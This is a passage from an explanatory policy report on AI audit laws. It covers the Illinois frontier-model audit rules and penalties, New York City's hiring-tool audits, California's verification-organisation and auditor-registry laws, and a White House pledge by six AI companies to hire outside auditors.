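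The developer chooses its own thresholds, so the audit mainly tests whether the developer did what it promised. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, and to hold back any model that scores above 40%. If the auditor finds that the company released five models during the year and tested one of them six days after its release, the auditor should report the late test as a departure from the framework. But the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the 40% threshold is safe, so a developer with a reckless threshold can comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

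The Act also lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to make vague promises. It is harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate testing" than a promise to run a particular test on a particular day. Publishing the frameworks offers some protection against vagueness, since outsiders can compare them and a developer must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

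The auditor receives access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention access to the model's weights or a right to test the model. An auditor could argue that checking a safety assessment requires repeating some of its tests, but the developer could reply that its records are enough. Audits that satisfy the Act could therefore qualify for very different AI Assurance Levels.

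The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer selects and pays the auditor, but payment must not depend on the findings. The audit provisions contain no rule on rotating auditors or on how much of an auditor's income may come from one client.

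### Publication and penalties in Illinois

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the state's Attorney General. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

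The Act entitles the two state offices to see the report on request, again with the permitted redactions. This provision therefore gives a regulator no clear right to read the original, even if it suspects the developer of removing an embarrassing finding. However, the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, so the evidence should still exist if there is an investigation or a lawsuit.

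Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can seek them, and the Act gives private individuals no right to sue. For a developer at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest companies it is negligible. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost about the same amount, so a company that cared only about money could save little or nothing by complying in the first year. Higher fines for later violations, and having to explain to customers why it refused an audit, are probably stronger incentives.

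| | New York City, Local Law 144 | Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers and agencies that use a covered hiring tool | Large developers of frontier models |
| What the auditor examines | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Compliance with the Act's framework and publication duties, and internal controls |
| What a poor result leads to | Nothing under this law | Publication, and possibly a fine |
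| What the public can read | A summary of the results | A summary and a redacted report |
| Highest penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

### California's verification organisations and auditor registry

California enacted two laws on auditors in September 2026, neither of which follows the Illinois model of compulsory annual audits. According to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework, effective 1 January, for independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that check AI models or systems. The state's Government Operations Agency will oversee the framework. Verification organisations will have to show suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards.

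The proposal changed on its way through the legislature. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, still described a bill about an "Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission". CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the enacted law as "Independent verification organizations".

A voluntary scheme can help buyers tell a competent assessor from a poor one. It is less useful for finding dangerous or unfair systems, because the companies with the most to hide can decline to take part. A bank that wanted its supplier's model checked would have to require the check in its contract.

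The other law, AB 1405, covers the registration of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it was enacted on the same day, 9 September. How much the law matters for decisions about jobs and loans depends on which auditors have to register. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analyses an April 2025 version that would have created an enrolment process for auditors of AI systems or models and set minimum standards for audits carried out under any state statute.

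Under that wording, the standards would cover someone who audits a hiring or lending tool because a California statute requires it, but probably not one a bank hires by choice. The legislature worked on the bill for another 17 months, so its final scope may differ, and it is uncertain whether auditors of hiring and lending tools have to register. A firm that does such work should check the enacted text.

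### Six companies' pledge to hire auditors

The federal government has obtained promises instead of passing a law. In September 2026 several AI companies signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

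| By the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | To set up a team of its own that watches over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | To engage an auditor from outside the company |
| December 2026 | To publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | To adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| January 2027 | To try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is complying |

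The pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the second commitment by signing a contract on December 31. But the pledge may bring auditors into these companies a year before Illinois requires it, which would give both sides time to learn what access an audit needs. How useful that year is depends on whether the companies publish the auditors' findings.

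### Three ways that assessment laws can fail

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Each of these failures is worth checking for in the new laws.

Illinois's law is better than New York City's at examining how risks arise. The Illinois auditor looks at decisions inside the company, including how the developer manages unreleased models it uses internally, while the New York auditor needs only a table of past results. If an employer changed its model's prompt a week after a New York audit, the audit's ratios might no longer describe the tool, yet the employer could rely on them for almost a year.

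Local Law 144 addresses everyday harms better than the Illinois Act does. It deals with bias in hiring, which affects a great many people, although it covers only sex, race and ethnicity, not age or disability. The Illinois Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. Even if the baker's bank were in Chicago, the state's audit of the model's developer would not examine how the model treats self-employed borrowers. Local Law 144 would not cover the bank's lending if it were in Manhattan, because the law applies to hiring.

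The center considers the New York law too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour. The published record is consistent with that view but cannot prove it, because researchers do not know how many employers improved or dropped a tool in response to an upcoming audit. At least one employer says it stopped using such tools in the city.

No audit has yet taken place in Illinois, so it is the hardest state in which to judge whether the laws protect companies more than the public. A favourable report could reassure customers even if the developer had set itself easy targets. But the developer must publish the findings, the auditor's method and any conflicts of interest, subject to redaction, which helps readers decide how much to trust the report. The danger is greater in California, because a company that volunteers for an assessment can choose the timing and subject to suit itself.

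### Who verifies the companies' claims

In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach behind the Illinois law. They write about SB 53, the 2025 California law on frontier AI that inspired it. Such a law relies on developers, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check what they say. They argue that AI changes too quickly for legislators to set detailed rules now, but that waiting could leave society exposed. The evidence that companies disclose can inform stricter rules later.

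This is a reasonable defence of letting developers choose their own thresholds for a few years, but it depends on the checking, and the report acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its system for assessing AI. The report appeared two months after the state enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, so it apparently means that those laws are not enough.

Illinois assigns much of the checking to private auditors, which brings in expertise that a state agency may lack. Government officials still have to read the reports, notice what is missing and decide whether to go to court. Their review can fall short even when expertise is available. DLA Piper reports that the New York City department enforcing the city's law did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when deciding whether employers had broken it.
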